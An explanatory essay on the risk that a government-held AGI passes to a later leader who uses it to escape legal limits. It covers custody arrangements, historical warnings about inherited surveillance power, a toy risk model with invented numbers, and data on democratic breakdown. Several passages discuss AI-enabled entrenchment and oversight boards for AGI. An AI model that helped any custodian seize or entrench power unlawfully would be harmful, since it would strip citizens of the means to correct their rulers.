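# Political succession risk when a government holds AGI

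## What it means for a government to hold AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Political succession risk is the chance that a government's AGI passes to a later leader who is willing and able to use it to escape legal limits or keep power unlawfully. Government offices outlast the people in them, so a state that builds, buys or commandeers an AGI hands it on at the next change of leader. Citizens who accept state control under one administration cannot know who will exercise it three elections later. The argument applies to any state, but most of the cases come from the United States because most of the leading developers are there.

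*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets a slightly higher bar for AGI, requiring human-level ability in all cognitive areas, but the political worry is much the same at either threshold.

### What changes hands

A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it. A copy works as well as the original, so a leader who leaves office with one still has the full model. A successor who receives a copy also needs the computers and the people who know how to operate them. Weights are hard to guard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing them. This gives governments one reason to become involved well before anyone talks of ownership.

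A model specification is a document that states how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Developers train the model to match it. The document doesn't bind a new custodian, who can write another and retrain the weights, but its wording still affects who controls the model on the day power changes hands. A model trained to obey "the president" would begin obeying the new president at noon on inauguration day without being modified. If the model were instead trained to obey a named person, that person would remain in control after their term ended.

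Custody is the effective power to decide who runs an AI system, for what purpose, and under which rules, regardless of who legally owns it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay, treats nationalization as a question of custody, access and the authority to release a model. It places formal seizure of a company at the far end of a long range of controls. A government can be almost anywhere on that range, and what its next leader inherits depends on its position.

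### Forms of custody and the first day in office

A government holds AGI most fully when it runs the project itself. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether they needed a government-led AGI project, and that Washington would commit to one. The same year, a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program". Washington had not committed to such a project by mid-2026, but the idea had prompted some detailed designs. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, technical teams report dangerous capabilities to a board and to officials whom the executive branch nominates. Congress gives the board binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model or widen a system's permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse includes "internal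 power grabs" among the emergencies the project should prepare for.

On the first day, a new president would gain command of the officials in charge and, through them, control of the weights, the computers and the staff. The president would not gain control of the board if Congress had protected its members from dismissal. The old specification would stay in place until someone retrained the model, which the new president could order the same day.

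A state-owned company puts more steps between the president and the AGI. The president directs the department that holds the shares, the department votes for directors, and the directors hire the chief executive who controls the weights. A new president therefore gains only the power to start replacing people, and the first replacement may take weeks. These steps may not give much protection, however. The OECD has found that state-owned firms suffer from "undue hands-on and politically motivated ownership interference", a finding that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes in arguing against nationalization. Executives who know who can dismiss them may do what the president wants before any formal vote.

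When a government owns a large but partial stake in an AI company, how it uses that stake depends on who casts its votes. The most detailed current example is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in June 2026. It would require AI companies with gross receipts above $200 million to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50 percent of every class. Half the votes is enough to block a shareholder resolution, but not to pass one if all the other holders vote against it. A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would cast the votes and choose representatives for each company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners, with Senate confirmation, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president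 could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Under these rules, a new president could at first only fill vacant seats, choosing from a list written by someone else. If the Senate had confirmed all seven commissioners in early 2027, a president who took office in January 2029 would have the same seven until 2032. But because the terms are not staggered, all seven seats would then become vacant at once, and if the president's party led both chambers, the president's allies would write the lists. The delay also lasts only as long as courts enforce the limit on removing commissioners.

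Minority stakes bring less formal power. In July 2026 CTV News, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, and that the government had already taken roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in whether to restrict the release of the company's models, even though 5 percent would decide few votes. A new president would inherit that interest along with the regulators who make the decision.

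A small stake can also carry special rights. According to Thierer, the Trump administration has used its special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar veto over an AI company's choice of customers or release dates would matter far more than the size of the stake. The terms of the deal would determine whether the next president inherited the veto.

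A government can compel access to AGI without owning shares in the company that develops it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require companies to accept contracts and put national-defence orders first. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the act would also let the president steer scarce computing power towards a government project, which could amount to a ban on large training runs elsewhere, though lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Presidential power over industry also has limits. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in the Forever Wars newsletter in November 2025, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman notes that the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and that Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse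 a year later.

A new president acquires the act's powers on the first day, whether or not any predecessor has used them against an AI company. But the new president inherits a copy of the weights only if an earlier order or contract required the company to deliver one to the government. If the company only answers government queries on its own servers, the new president inherits a customer's access and has to issue new orders to get more.

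The loosest form of custody works through licences, export rules and contracts. The June 2026 executive order that The Cairo Review describes rejected licensing but set up a voluntary channel for the government to see new frontier models, the most capable ones, for 30 days before release. That same month, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because of a reported way around its safeguards. A new president would inherit the contracts on their existing terms, and could choose the heads of the agencies that apply the rules and rewrite the executive order. A rewrite could tighten or loosen government control. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of large models to share safety-test results with the government, and his successor revoked it on taking office in January 2025.

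Soft nationalization is the growth of this kind of control over private AI companies without a transfer of ownership. (Thierer also uses "soft" for equity stakes, which do transfer part of the ownership.) An essay in the Cairo Review expects it to advance in stages: mandatory reporting, then government permission for certain training runs and releases, then classified versions of the models in secure facilities. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. In mid-2026 the essay judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization was already under way, with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use as one sign of it. The stage reached matters to a successor, because reporting rules provide information, while a new president could use a model already running inside classified networks.

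Prime ministers get the same powers through their ministers, and they usually take office with a parliamentary majority that can also change the governing statute. A legal barrier would therefore constrain them less than it would an American president facing a hostile Congress. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese state has less need to seize private laboratories because it can already steer them through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. A new leader there would gain custody of AGI along with command of the party and the ministries, and it would hardly matter who owned shares in the laboratories.

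### Succession and the hostile successor

In all these forms, legal power belongs to an office. The person who negotiated the stake or signed the order may have meant it for a narrow purpose, but the next office-holder inherits the power as written. Succession is any change in who holds executive office, whether by election, death, resignation or force. A hostile successor is a later office-holder who would use AGI to escape legal limits or to keep power unlawfully. Both words need testing, because people can easily stretch "hostile" to cover any leader they dislike and "successor" to cover any leader who misbehaves.

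Reversing the previous government's AI policy, as Donald Trump did when he revoked the Biden order, does not in itself make an elected leader a hostile successor. The definition depends on how the leader treats the limits of the office. A leader who acts within the law, obeys the courts and leaves after losing an election is not hostile, even if the new policy turns out to be dangerous. Some cases are harder to classify. A leader might persuade a compliant legislature to repeal the limits and then lawfully do what the old law forbade. If the AGI helped to intimidate legislators or judges, the leader has in effect escaped the limits. Otherwise, people will disagree about when, or whether, the leader became a hostile successor.

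Self-coups, in which a leader already in office unlawfully seizes more power, are harder to classify. If the president who founded a state AGI project uses it four years later to cancel an election, there has been no succession, because custody of the system has not changed hands, however grave the result. If the same president inherited the project, the case is a succession risk, even though the harm came years after the handover and no scrutiny on inauguration day would have caught it. A limit on what any president can do with the system covers both cases, whereas a lock that applies only during transitions does not constrain the founder.

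An officer who takes power by force is a case of hostile succession. It is a succession because the officer now holds executive office in fact, and it is hostile because keeping that office is itself unlawful. Whether the officer also gains custody of the AGI depends on practical circumstances. The officer might gain control of a state-run project on a military base. A 10 percent shareholding would give the officer only as much control as company executives chose to allow, and a copy of the weights would be useless without a data centre and engineers willing to run it. Conversely, soldiers who capture the data centre but not the government gain custody without succession.

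### Who wants public ownership, and who would control it next

Public ownership of AI companies appeared in draft legislation and presidential remarks in 2026, but few people in the debate have addressed the next change of leader. Senator Sanders's bill addresses it through fixed terms for the commission's members and limits on their dismissal, though its stated purpose is to take decisions away from "Big Tech oligarchs", not to guard against a future president. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress.

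The Trump administration's idea was much vaguer. In early June, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) noted that the White House had not disclosed how much it wanted to own or how it would use a stake. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into savings accounts for citizens. A fund would keep the voting rights together for the next administration to inherit, whereas individual accounts could disperse them, depending on who voted the shares.

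In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders propose turning the companies' research arms into public agencies modeled on the national labs, and running their computing as a utility under local or regional ownership. The plan would apply only if the market gave up on the companies, and Congress would oversee it. Schneier and Sanders don't say who would appoint the agencies' heads or what a later president could order them to do, which is a serious gap in a plan that rests on "democratic control". They would also steer the labs away from AGI and towards useful everyday tools, which would leave a successor less to abuse if the successor kept to that policy.

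In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, a November essay, Ackerman (2026) argues for confiscation without waiting for a failure and says the owners "should get nothing". He treats the issue as one of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act. His 2025 newsletter explains the mechanism at more length. There he relies on presidential power throughout, suggests pressing the Supreme Court to abandon the precedent that stopped Truman, and never considers a later president. If the Court did abandon that precedent, every later president would be free of it too, including one whose aims Ackerman would detest. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also support public stakes but emphasize their civic benefits.

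Thierer's June 2026 essay opposes every version, from full ownership to profit-sharing. He expects political control to slow innovation, reward well-connected firms and weaken the country against its rivals, and he prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His point closest to succession is that officials who hold stakes in AI companies can pressure them to change what the models will say, much as, he argues, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. Thierer does not discuss succession either. He objects to government control itself, so his argument would apply equally to a stake controlled by a scrupulous president, and it leaves open whether a private company could resist an unscrupulous one.

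In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick describes the proposed government stake in OpenAI as a cut that Trump demands for leaving the companies alone, and considers it worse than anything a Democrat has proposed. His objection is to Trump in particular, but a later president of either party could inherit any shares the Treasury acquires in 2026.

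## The argument from succession, premise by premise

The fear that a bad leader will inherit what a better one built is much older than AI. It has come up repeatedly in American politics since the Second World War, though what the leader would inherit has changed.

### From a legal principle to a regulator

In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed near his California home after the army ordered out everyone of Japanese descent. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, troubled more by the Court's approval of the order than by the order itself. He reasoned that a military order seldom outlasts the emergency and can be revoked by the next commander, but an opinion that finds the order constitutional stays in the law, where the principle behind it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any authority with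 a plausible claim of urgent need. Jackson had already seen this happen. The Court had earlier upheld a curfew on the same group and said it was deciding only the curfew, yet the majority now used that decision to justify driving people from their homes.

Jackson wrote that if the war power fell into "irresponsible and unscrupulous hands", the courts could not restrain it, and the chief restraint would be the political judgment of the leader's contemporaries. Barrett (2005), in *Justice Jackson’s Korematsu Dissent*, praises Jackson's candour about how weakly civilian courts limit a wartime executive.

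Senator Frank Church applied the same worry to surveillance technology in August 1975, while leading a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies. Speaking on television about the National Security Agency (NSA), without naming it, he accepted that the country needed to intercept messages abroad. But he warned that the government could turn that ability on Americans at any time, and that if a dictator took charge "there would be no way to fight back", because the state could learn of any attempt to organize resistance. Church wanted law and proper supervision. When President Ford banned political assassinations by executive order, Church objected that any later president could cancel the ban with another order. Presidents Carter and Reagan did replace Ford's order, but both kept the ban, which shows that a weak rule can last a long time if nobody in office wants to break it.

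Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists secret NSA documents in 2013, said in an interview that only policy restrained the surveillance system, so a newly elected leader could cite some crisis and "flip the switch", and the public could do nothing about it. He called the result "turnkey tyranny" (transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *You're Being Watched*, 2013). His interviewer, Glenn Greenwald, recalled Church's warning in a column on Common Dreams (2013) the same month.

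The political blogger Kevin Drum was unimpressed, replying in *When You Get Right Down To It, Everything is Policy* (Mother Jones, 2013) that once a capability exists, policy is always the only restriction on it, whether that policy is a statute, a court's supervision or an agency's internal rule. Social Security is "merely a policy" too. Drum is right, so the fact that only policy stands in the way can't be a decisive objection to government AGI. But policies differ in how many people have to agree before they change. A president needs Congress to abolish Social Security, but may need only a new internal rule to point a surveillance system at domestic opponents, and can keep that rule secret. Drum counted secrecy as a legitimate complaint.

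No dictator took power between Church's warning and Snowden's, but the NSA still turned its surveillance capability on Americans under ordinary presidents. As Patel (2026) recounts in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a 2001 law let the agency collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency read the law as permission to collect the records of every phone call in America, and it ran the programme for years under secret court approval.

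The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, then argued that AI removes the shortage of staff that used to limit surveillance. He estimates that a cheap model could inspect one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year.

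But Patel worries most about leaders abusing AI regulation. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that writing them into law would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticized the president's tariffs, or call its refusal to help with surveillance a threat to national security. His evidence is that the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two laws written for other purposes: a 2018 provision against Chinese components in military hardware, and the Defense Production Act. In this version of the argument, a hostile successor would need only the power to decide which models may exist, not access to a model's weights.

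Patel concedes that no government will leave such a powerful technology completely unregulated, and that rules could help developers who, without them, would cut corners on safety to keep up with rivals. He would ban specific destructive uses and pass laws against government abuse, but he admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a despot could not exploit.

### The five premises

Applied to a government that holds AGI, the argument runs as follows:

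1. Custody of the system passes with the office.
2. A hostile leader may take that office.
3. AGI would let that leader do lasting harm.
4. The safeguards may fail.
5. Private ownership would do better.

The first four premises support only the conclusion that AGI held by a government is dangerous. The case for leaving AGI with companies also depends on the fifth.

Custody of the AGI need not pass entirely to the next president, because Congress could give part of it to a board outside the president's command, such as the one in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) casts doubt on whether such checks would last in a single central project, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and so easier to reverse. But if custody does stay outside the presidency, the hostile president inherits an office without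 an AGI, and the argument then applies to whoever controls the board.

One objection to the premise about hostile leaders is that voters and parties keep most would-be autocrats out of office. How well they do this is an empirical question, but the premise requires only a modest chance that any given leader is hostile, because a government that keeps AGI for decades will have many leaders. If that chance were zero, inheritance would be harmless, but the project's founder could still abuse AGI, and the kind of overreach that produced the phone-records programme could still occur.

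On lasting harm, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that advanced technology, including better surveillance and lie detection, could let regimes entrench themselves and then last an extremely long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Patel offers part of an explanation. People can check a government by disobeying it, as East German border guards did when they declined to shoot in 1989, but a workforce of AIs trained to obey would not. The remaining means of correction are elections and courts. If they still work, voters can remove a hostile leader who has AGI, and the argument reduces to the ordinary case for checks on any powerful agency.

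The premise that safeguards may fail is easy to grant, because it is true of any rule. Critics can reply that how often they fail matters, and that several strong barriers together might fail very rarely. If the barriers never failed, a hostile leader would inherit a system they could not use for hostile purposes, and public custody would be safe from this danger.

The premise about private ownership is the most open to challenge. A company's owners are unelected and may abuse the system themselves, and a hostile government may be able to force the company to cooperate. Patel defends private development on the assumption that many companies will have comparable AI. He agrees that if a single entity gained an insurmountable lead, it should not be a private company. Forethought guesses that centralizing Western AGI development would probably do net harm because it concentrates power, but calls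 the question very uncertain. It also compares one project with several, rather than public with private ownership. If the premise is false, government AGI is still as dangerous, but that danger is no reason to prefer a company. One could instead limit what any custodian can do, or decide not to build the system.

### A model with invented numbers

Whether the argument favours private ownership depends on how often each of these things happens. A small model with invented numbers makes the comparison explicit.

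Let p be the chance, in any one term, that a hostile leader holds office, and let s be the chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk in one term is ps. The chance of getting through n terms without a failure is (1 − ps)^n, so the risk over n terms is

1 − (1 − ps)^n.

With p = 0.1 and s = 0.5, each term carries a 5% risk. Over five terms, or twenty years of American presidents, the risk is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Over ten terms it is about 40%. Halving either p or s lowers the five-term risk to about 12%, but the designers of an AGI project can do something about s and very little about p.

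Under private ownership the owner may abuse the system, with chance c per term. A hostile leader may also get hold of it through threats, regulation or seizure. Let g be the chance that a hostile government, once in office, gains control of the company and can then use the system as it likes. The risk per term is roughly c + pg, compared with ps under public custody. Private ownership is safer only if

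c < p(s − g).

With g = 0.3, the limit on c is 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 2% per term. (The exact limit is 2.06%, because adding the two risks slightly overcounts when both events could happen in the same term.) An owner with a 1% chance of abuse per term would lower the five-term risk from 23% to about 18%, while an owner with a 4% chance would raise it to about 30%.

The table changes one number at a time.

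| Invented case | Five-term risk under public custody | Private ownership is safer if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, s = 0.5, g = 0.3 | 23% | 2% |
| Hostile leaders rarer: p = 0.02 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Hostile leaders commoner: p = 0.3 | 56% | 6% |
| Stronger public safeguards: s = 0.2 | 10% | no value of c |
| Weaker public safeguards: s = 0.8 | 34% | 5% |
| Company resists better: g = 0.1 | 23% | 4% |
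| Company resists worse: g = 0.6 | 23% | no value of c |

If g is at least as large as s, private ownership can't be safer, however scrupulous the owner. A company protects the public from a hostile leader only to the extent that it resists better than the government's own safeguards do. A low p also makes the standard for owners stricter, because when hostile leaders are rare, the company has little to protect anyone from and the owner's conduct accounts for most of the risk.

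### When the assumptions fail

The formula treats terms as independent, so one hostile leader neither makes the next more likely nor weakens the safeguards. But a leader who tries and fails to misuse the system may still dismiss the inspectors before leaving office. If s starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 each term, the five-term risk is about 30%. Dependence can also lower the risk. When hostile leaders come in runs, because the same person or movement keeps winning, the same average p means fewer separate episodes. In the extreme case, where a single draw decides all five terms, the risk is only 5%.

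The value of s also depends on what earlier governments built, and more oversight does not always lower it. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a single change of government similarly. The successor is autocratic with probability δ, democratic constraints then fail with probability F, and the expected loss is δΩF, where Ω is the loss if they fail. F corresponds to s and covers both openly illegal acts and harmful acts that comply with procedure.

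Compliant abuse works by trial and error. A government that uses AI to make administrative decisions needs a review process that passes or flags each one. A successor can submit a draft order, see what the reviewers flag, revise it and try again. Let ρ be the chance that one draft passes and could do serious damage, and ψ the chance that it then survives legal challenge long enough to matter. In Peterson's model, the chance that at least one of M drafts succeeds is 1 − (1 − ρψ)^M at each point of decision. If ρψ is 2%, another invented number, the successor has about a 10% chance with five drafts and about 64% with fifty.

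Standard rules therefore reduce the total risk at first, by making open violations easier to catch. Past some point they can increase it, because a successor can learn uniform approval criteria in one office and exploit them in the next. Peterson separates the two effects and finds that better audit records always lower the risk, while more standardized criteria always raise it. This is a mathematical result about administrative AI, without supporting data, and Peterson allows that clear rules might shrink the legal grey area fast enough to cancel the harm. The remedies are sensible in any case: limiting how many drafts political appointees can submit, keeping reviewers separate from the people who carry out decisions, and speeding up appeals.

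Peterson also points out that AI systems often share tools, training data and guardrails, so a trick that beats one may beat others, which would make stacking barriers less effective. Suppose an AGI project has three barriers and a hostile leader can get past each of them 80% of the time. If the barriers are independent, all three fail about 51% of the time, close to the value of s used above. If one trick gets past all three, s is 0.8 and the five-term risk rises from 23% to 34%.

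The assumption that an owner's abuse would be as harmful as a hostile leader's is more doubtful, because a government starts with an army, police and prisons that a company lacks. If an owner's abuse did a quarter of the damage, the limit on c would rise from 2% to 8%. If it did twice the damage, perhaps because citizens had no vote to remove the owner, the limit would fall to 1%. The formula also uses the chance of at least one failure, which is the right measure when the first failure is permanent. If a country can recover, the length and severity of each failure also matter.

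The model is too favourable to the government because it assumes that nobody abuses a public AGI unless a hostile leader is in office. The phone-records programme is evidence against that assumption. Let b be the chance per term that officials misuse the system under a law-abiding leader. The condition becomes c < b + p(s − g). If public and private managers are equally likely to misbehave, b and c cancel, and the choice depends only on whether s is larger than g.

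Public ownership might also change p. Control of an AGI would make the presidency more valuable, which could attract worse candidates. If public ownership raised p from 10% to 15%, and private ownership left it at 10%, the limit on c would rise from 2% to 4.5%.

Finally, the model contains only one company. If there were five, and each independently had a 70% chance of holding out against a hostile government, the chance that at least one would give in is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If the leader needs only one compliant company, g is far above s and private ownership is the worse option. Patel expects something like this because he thinks some vendor will always be willing, so he puts his hope in laws and norms rather than corporate courage. But competition also gives many others capable AI, and Forethought expects rival projects to have the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice.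 A competitive industry therefore makes it easier for a hostile leader to get an AGI but harder to dominate everyone else with it. Which effect matters more depends on what the leader wants the system for. Watching camera feeds takes only an adequate model, but overpowering rivals who have good models may take the best one.

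## How likely a hostile leader is to take office

Nobody has measured p, the chance that a hostile leader holds office in a given term, and the model above used invented values. Political scientists do count coups and collapses of democracy, the main routes by which a hostile leader could come to control an AGI. Their counts give a rough idea of how large p might be.

### Elected leaders

A would-be autocrat can win an ordinary election and then dismantle the limits on the office. Svolik calls this an executive takeover. His *Polarization versus Democracy* examined democratic breakdowns from 1973 to 2018 and found that executive takeovers have become the most common kind since the Cold War. Knowt's study notes on the article list 88 executive takeovers and 46 military coups, and put takeovers at 80% of breakdowns since 2000.

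The share of democratic breakdowns caused by incumbents depends on the period and the definition of democracy. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, sorted breakdowns by cause. On the Polity scale, which goes back to the early 1800s, incumbents caused 49% of them and coups 44%. On Freedom House's ratings, which begin in 1972, incumbents caused 76% and coups 23%. Elected leaders are therefore the main danger to democracies today, though Treisman attributes the change to a steep fall in coups, with no unusual rise in takeovers by incumbents.

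These shares don't measure how often voters choose such a leader. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, count about two dozen countries since the turn of the century where presidents or prime ministers have harassed the press, weakened the courts and defied the legislature. That is roughly one new country a year among about 90 democracies, or a little over 1% per democracy per year. This crude average combines rich and poor countries and counts each country only once.

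Some leaders reach office lawfully and later turn suddenly against its limits. In 2021 President Kais Saied of Tunisia carried out a self-coup, then held elections that most parties boycotted. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, but the legislature voted it down within hours.

### Coups and unplanned successions

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an overt and unconstitutional attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting leader. Powell and Thyne call it successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They recorded seven coups between January 2008 and December 2010, and almost three dozen over the decade. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* points out that this definition leaves out self-coups, because the target must be the incumbent.

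The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* registry covers 1945 to 2023 and contains 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies that were never carried out. About 56% of the coups that plotters launched succeeded. Colpus, a dataset by John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright, separates coups that bring down a regime from "reshuffling" coups that replace only the leader. A reshuffling coup inside a dictatorship would not appear in any count of democratic breakdowns, but it could still give a new leader control of an AGI.

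This route looks unlikely in the United States and other rich democracies. Treisman re-examined a study of 20 Latin American countries that linked political elites' attitudes to democratic breakdown between 1945 and 2005. The link disappeared when he removed Argentina and Uruguay, where radical militaries had favoured dictatorship. He sees no such military in today's Western democracies, though he says one would be a reason to worry.

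A leader can also take office because the previous one died, resigned or lost a vote in the legislature. Nine of the 45 people who have been US president were vice-presidents who took over in this way. The most recent, Gerald Ford in 1974, had never won a national election, even as vice-president. In Peru, an extreme case, voters directly elected only one of the seven presidents since 2021, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). No dataset suggests that unelected successors are more hostile than elected ones, but these successions add unscheduled handovers, sometimes with only hours to prepare.

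### The dispute over base rates

In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. No democracy in their sample fell while its income per person was above $6,055 (in 1985 prices), Argentina's level in 1975. If that pattern holds, the countries most likely to build AGI are also among the least likely to lose their democracies.

Treisman extended this kind of analysis with much longer records, using survival models, which estimate the chance that a democracy will fail in a given year if it has lasted until then. The predictors include income, economic growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and the political systems of neighbouring countries. The main samples range from 1,855 country-years using Freedom House's ratings to 4,148 using the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy. Those using Polity and Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem)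 data fall in between.

Using the latest data he had, Treisman estimated the annual risk of democratic breakdown for a country like the United States at 0.04% on Polity, 0.07% on V-Dem, 0.6% on Freedom House and one in five million on the Lexical Index. On the Polity measure, democracy was 115 times more likely to fail in Germany in 1932 than in the United States in 2018. Leaving aside foreign occupation, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. American income in 2018 was about $55,000. These figures come from the 2021 draft. The published article, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023), again concludes that the probability of breakdown in the United States is "extremely low".

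The highest of these estimates is 30,000 times the lowest, so they support "unlikely" much better than they support any particular number. Treisman warns against taking the exact figures too seriously. He tested simpler models, which used only income and state capacity, on the years 2000 to 2018. They predicted the number of failures almost exactly on three measures, but on V-Dem's measure they predicted 19 and there were 40. Adding growth and democratic history raised that prediction to 46. He could not find a reliable measure of polarization to include. The models also include nothing about the person in office, so their estimates don't depend on whether a president is scrupulous.

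Researchers also disagree about how much a long democratic history protects a country from its own leaders. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), an earlier article by Svolik, found that new democracies become safer from coups as they consolidate, but not from takeovers by incumbents. In Treisman's Polity results, higher income and more years of democracy are both associated with a lower risk of either event. If Svolik's pattern also holds for old democracies, the age of American democracy is weak evidence about its risk of an incumbent takeover, the route most likely to matter there.

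Researchers also disagree about whether democracy is declining at all. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argued that most evidence for a global decline comes from experts' ratings, which may reflect the experts' mood. They looked at more objective indicators, such as how incumbents perform in elections, and found little evidence of a decline over the previous decade. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agreed that leaders were not entrenching themselves more effectively than before.

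Defenders of the ratings answer that "objective" indicators also involve hidden judgments, and that election results miss much of what a leader can do to courts and civil liberties. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) supports a middle position. It used observable indicators to predict the scores in three prominent democracy indices, and found that backsliding began later and was milder than some of the indices suggested. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), their reply to critics, Little and Meng say everyone agrees that some countries are backsliding. Backsliding in individual countries matters more here than the global average, because only a few governments are likely to hold AGI in the near future.

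The United States now appears among the countries where democracy is declining. The V-Dem Institute's annual report (Nord et al.) scores each country from 0 to 1 on a liberal democracy index that combines elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The drop in 2025 alone was 24%, the largest one-year fall in a record that begins in 1789, and the country fell from 20th to 51st of 179. V-Dem reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, which still has free and fair elections but weaker checks on its leaders. The score for Congress's constraints on the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61.

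Little and Meng's objection applies to these scores, because V-Dem relies on expert coders. But some of the supporting evidence is easy to count. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, and that he dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. The election scores are still based on the 2024 vote, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. Its next annual report should be the first to reflect the November 2026 midterms.

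The new rating weakens the case that wealth and age protect a democracy, though it doesn't refute Treisman's main estimate, since V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy. In Treisman's data, the richest country to lose V-Dem's liberal status was Poland in 2016, at about $25,000 per person, and the one that had held it longest was Portugal, at 44 years. The United States was more than twice as rich and had held the status for over 50 years. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older theories of democratic stability would have shown the risk in the United States.

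Commenting later on Trump's second term, Treisman told Gultasli in the interview *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test* that he was sure Trump would move towards a more authoritarian system if free to do so. He called the Republican Congress's docility troubling but still saw substantial resistance, and he reserved judgment on whether American democracy was eroding for good.

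Other scholars are more pessimistic. Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Threat Index*, an undated page that draws on a pool of about 1,000 academics, puts the chance of democratic breakdown in the United States at 19.2% over four years. Spread evenly, that is about 5% a year, roughly 75 times Treisman's V-Dem estimate. The academics can consider current events that his models leave out, but they may share the bias Little and Meng suspect in expert coders.

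### Leaders who try and fail

Even a perfect estimate of the breakdown rate would be too low for p, because p also includes hostile leaders who take office but fail to cause a breakdown. Treisman's V-Dem estimate of the breakdown rate comes to about 0.3% per four-year term. If one attempt in ten succeeds, about 3% of terms would contain an attempt. Yoon's martial law was an attempt that failed, so it would not appear in a dataset of breakdowns.

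Failed attempts matter because the barriers that stopped them may not stop a leader with AGI. Other leaders never try because they expect to fail, so they don't appear in any dataset. They are harmless while they expect to fail, but AGI could change that expectation.

V-Dem's figures give some idea of how often leaders succeed in ending democracy once it starts to decline. In 2025 Nord and colleagues listed 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 (54%) were no longer democracies. This is only a rough success rate because the list omits countries where the decline has ended, either because democracy recovered, as in South Korea, or because leaders had finished building stable autocracies, as in Russia and Türkiye. Eight of the 13 remaining democracies also joined the list only in the last two years, so their outcomes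 are still open.

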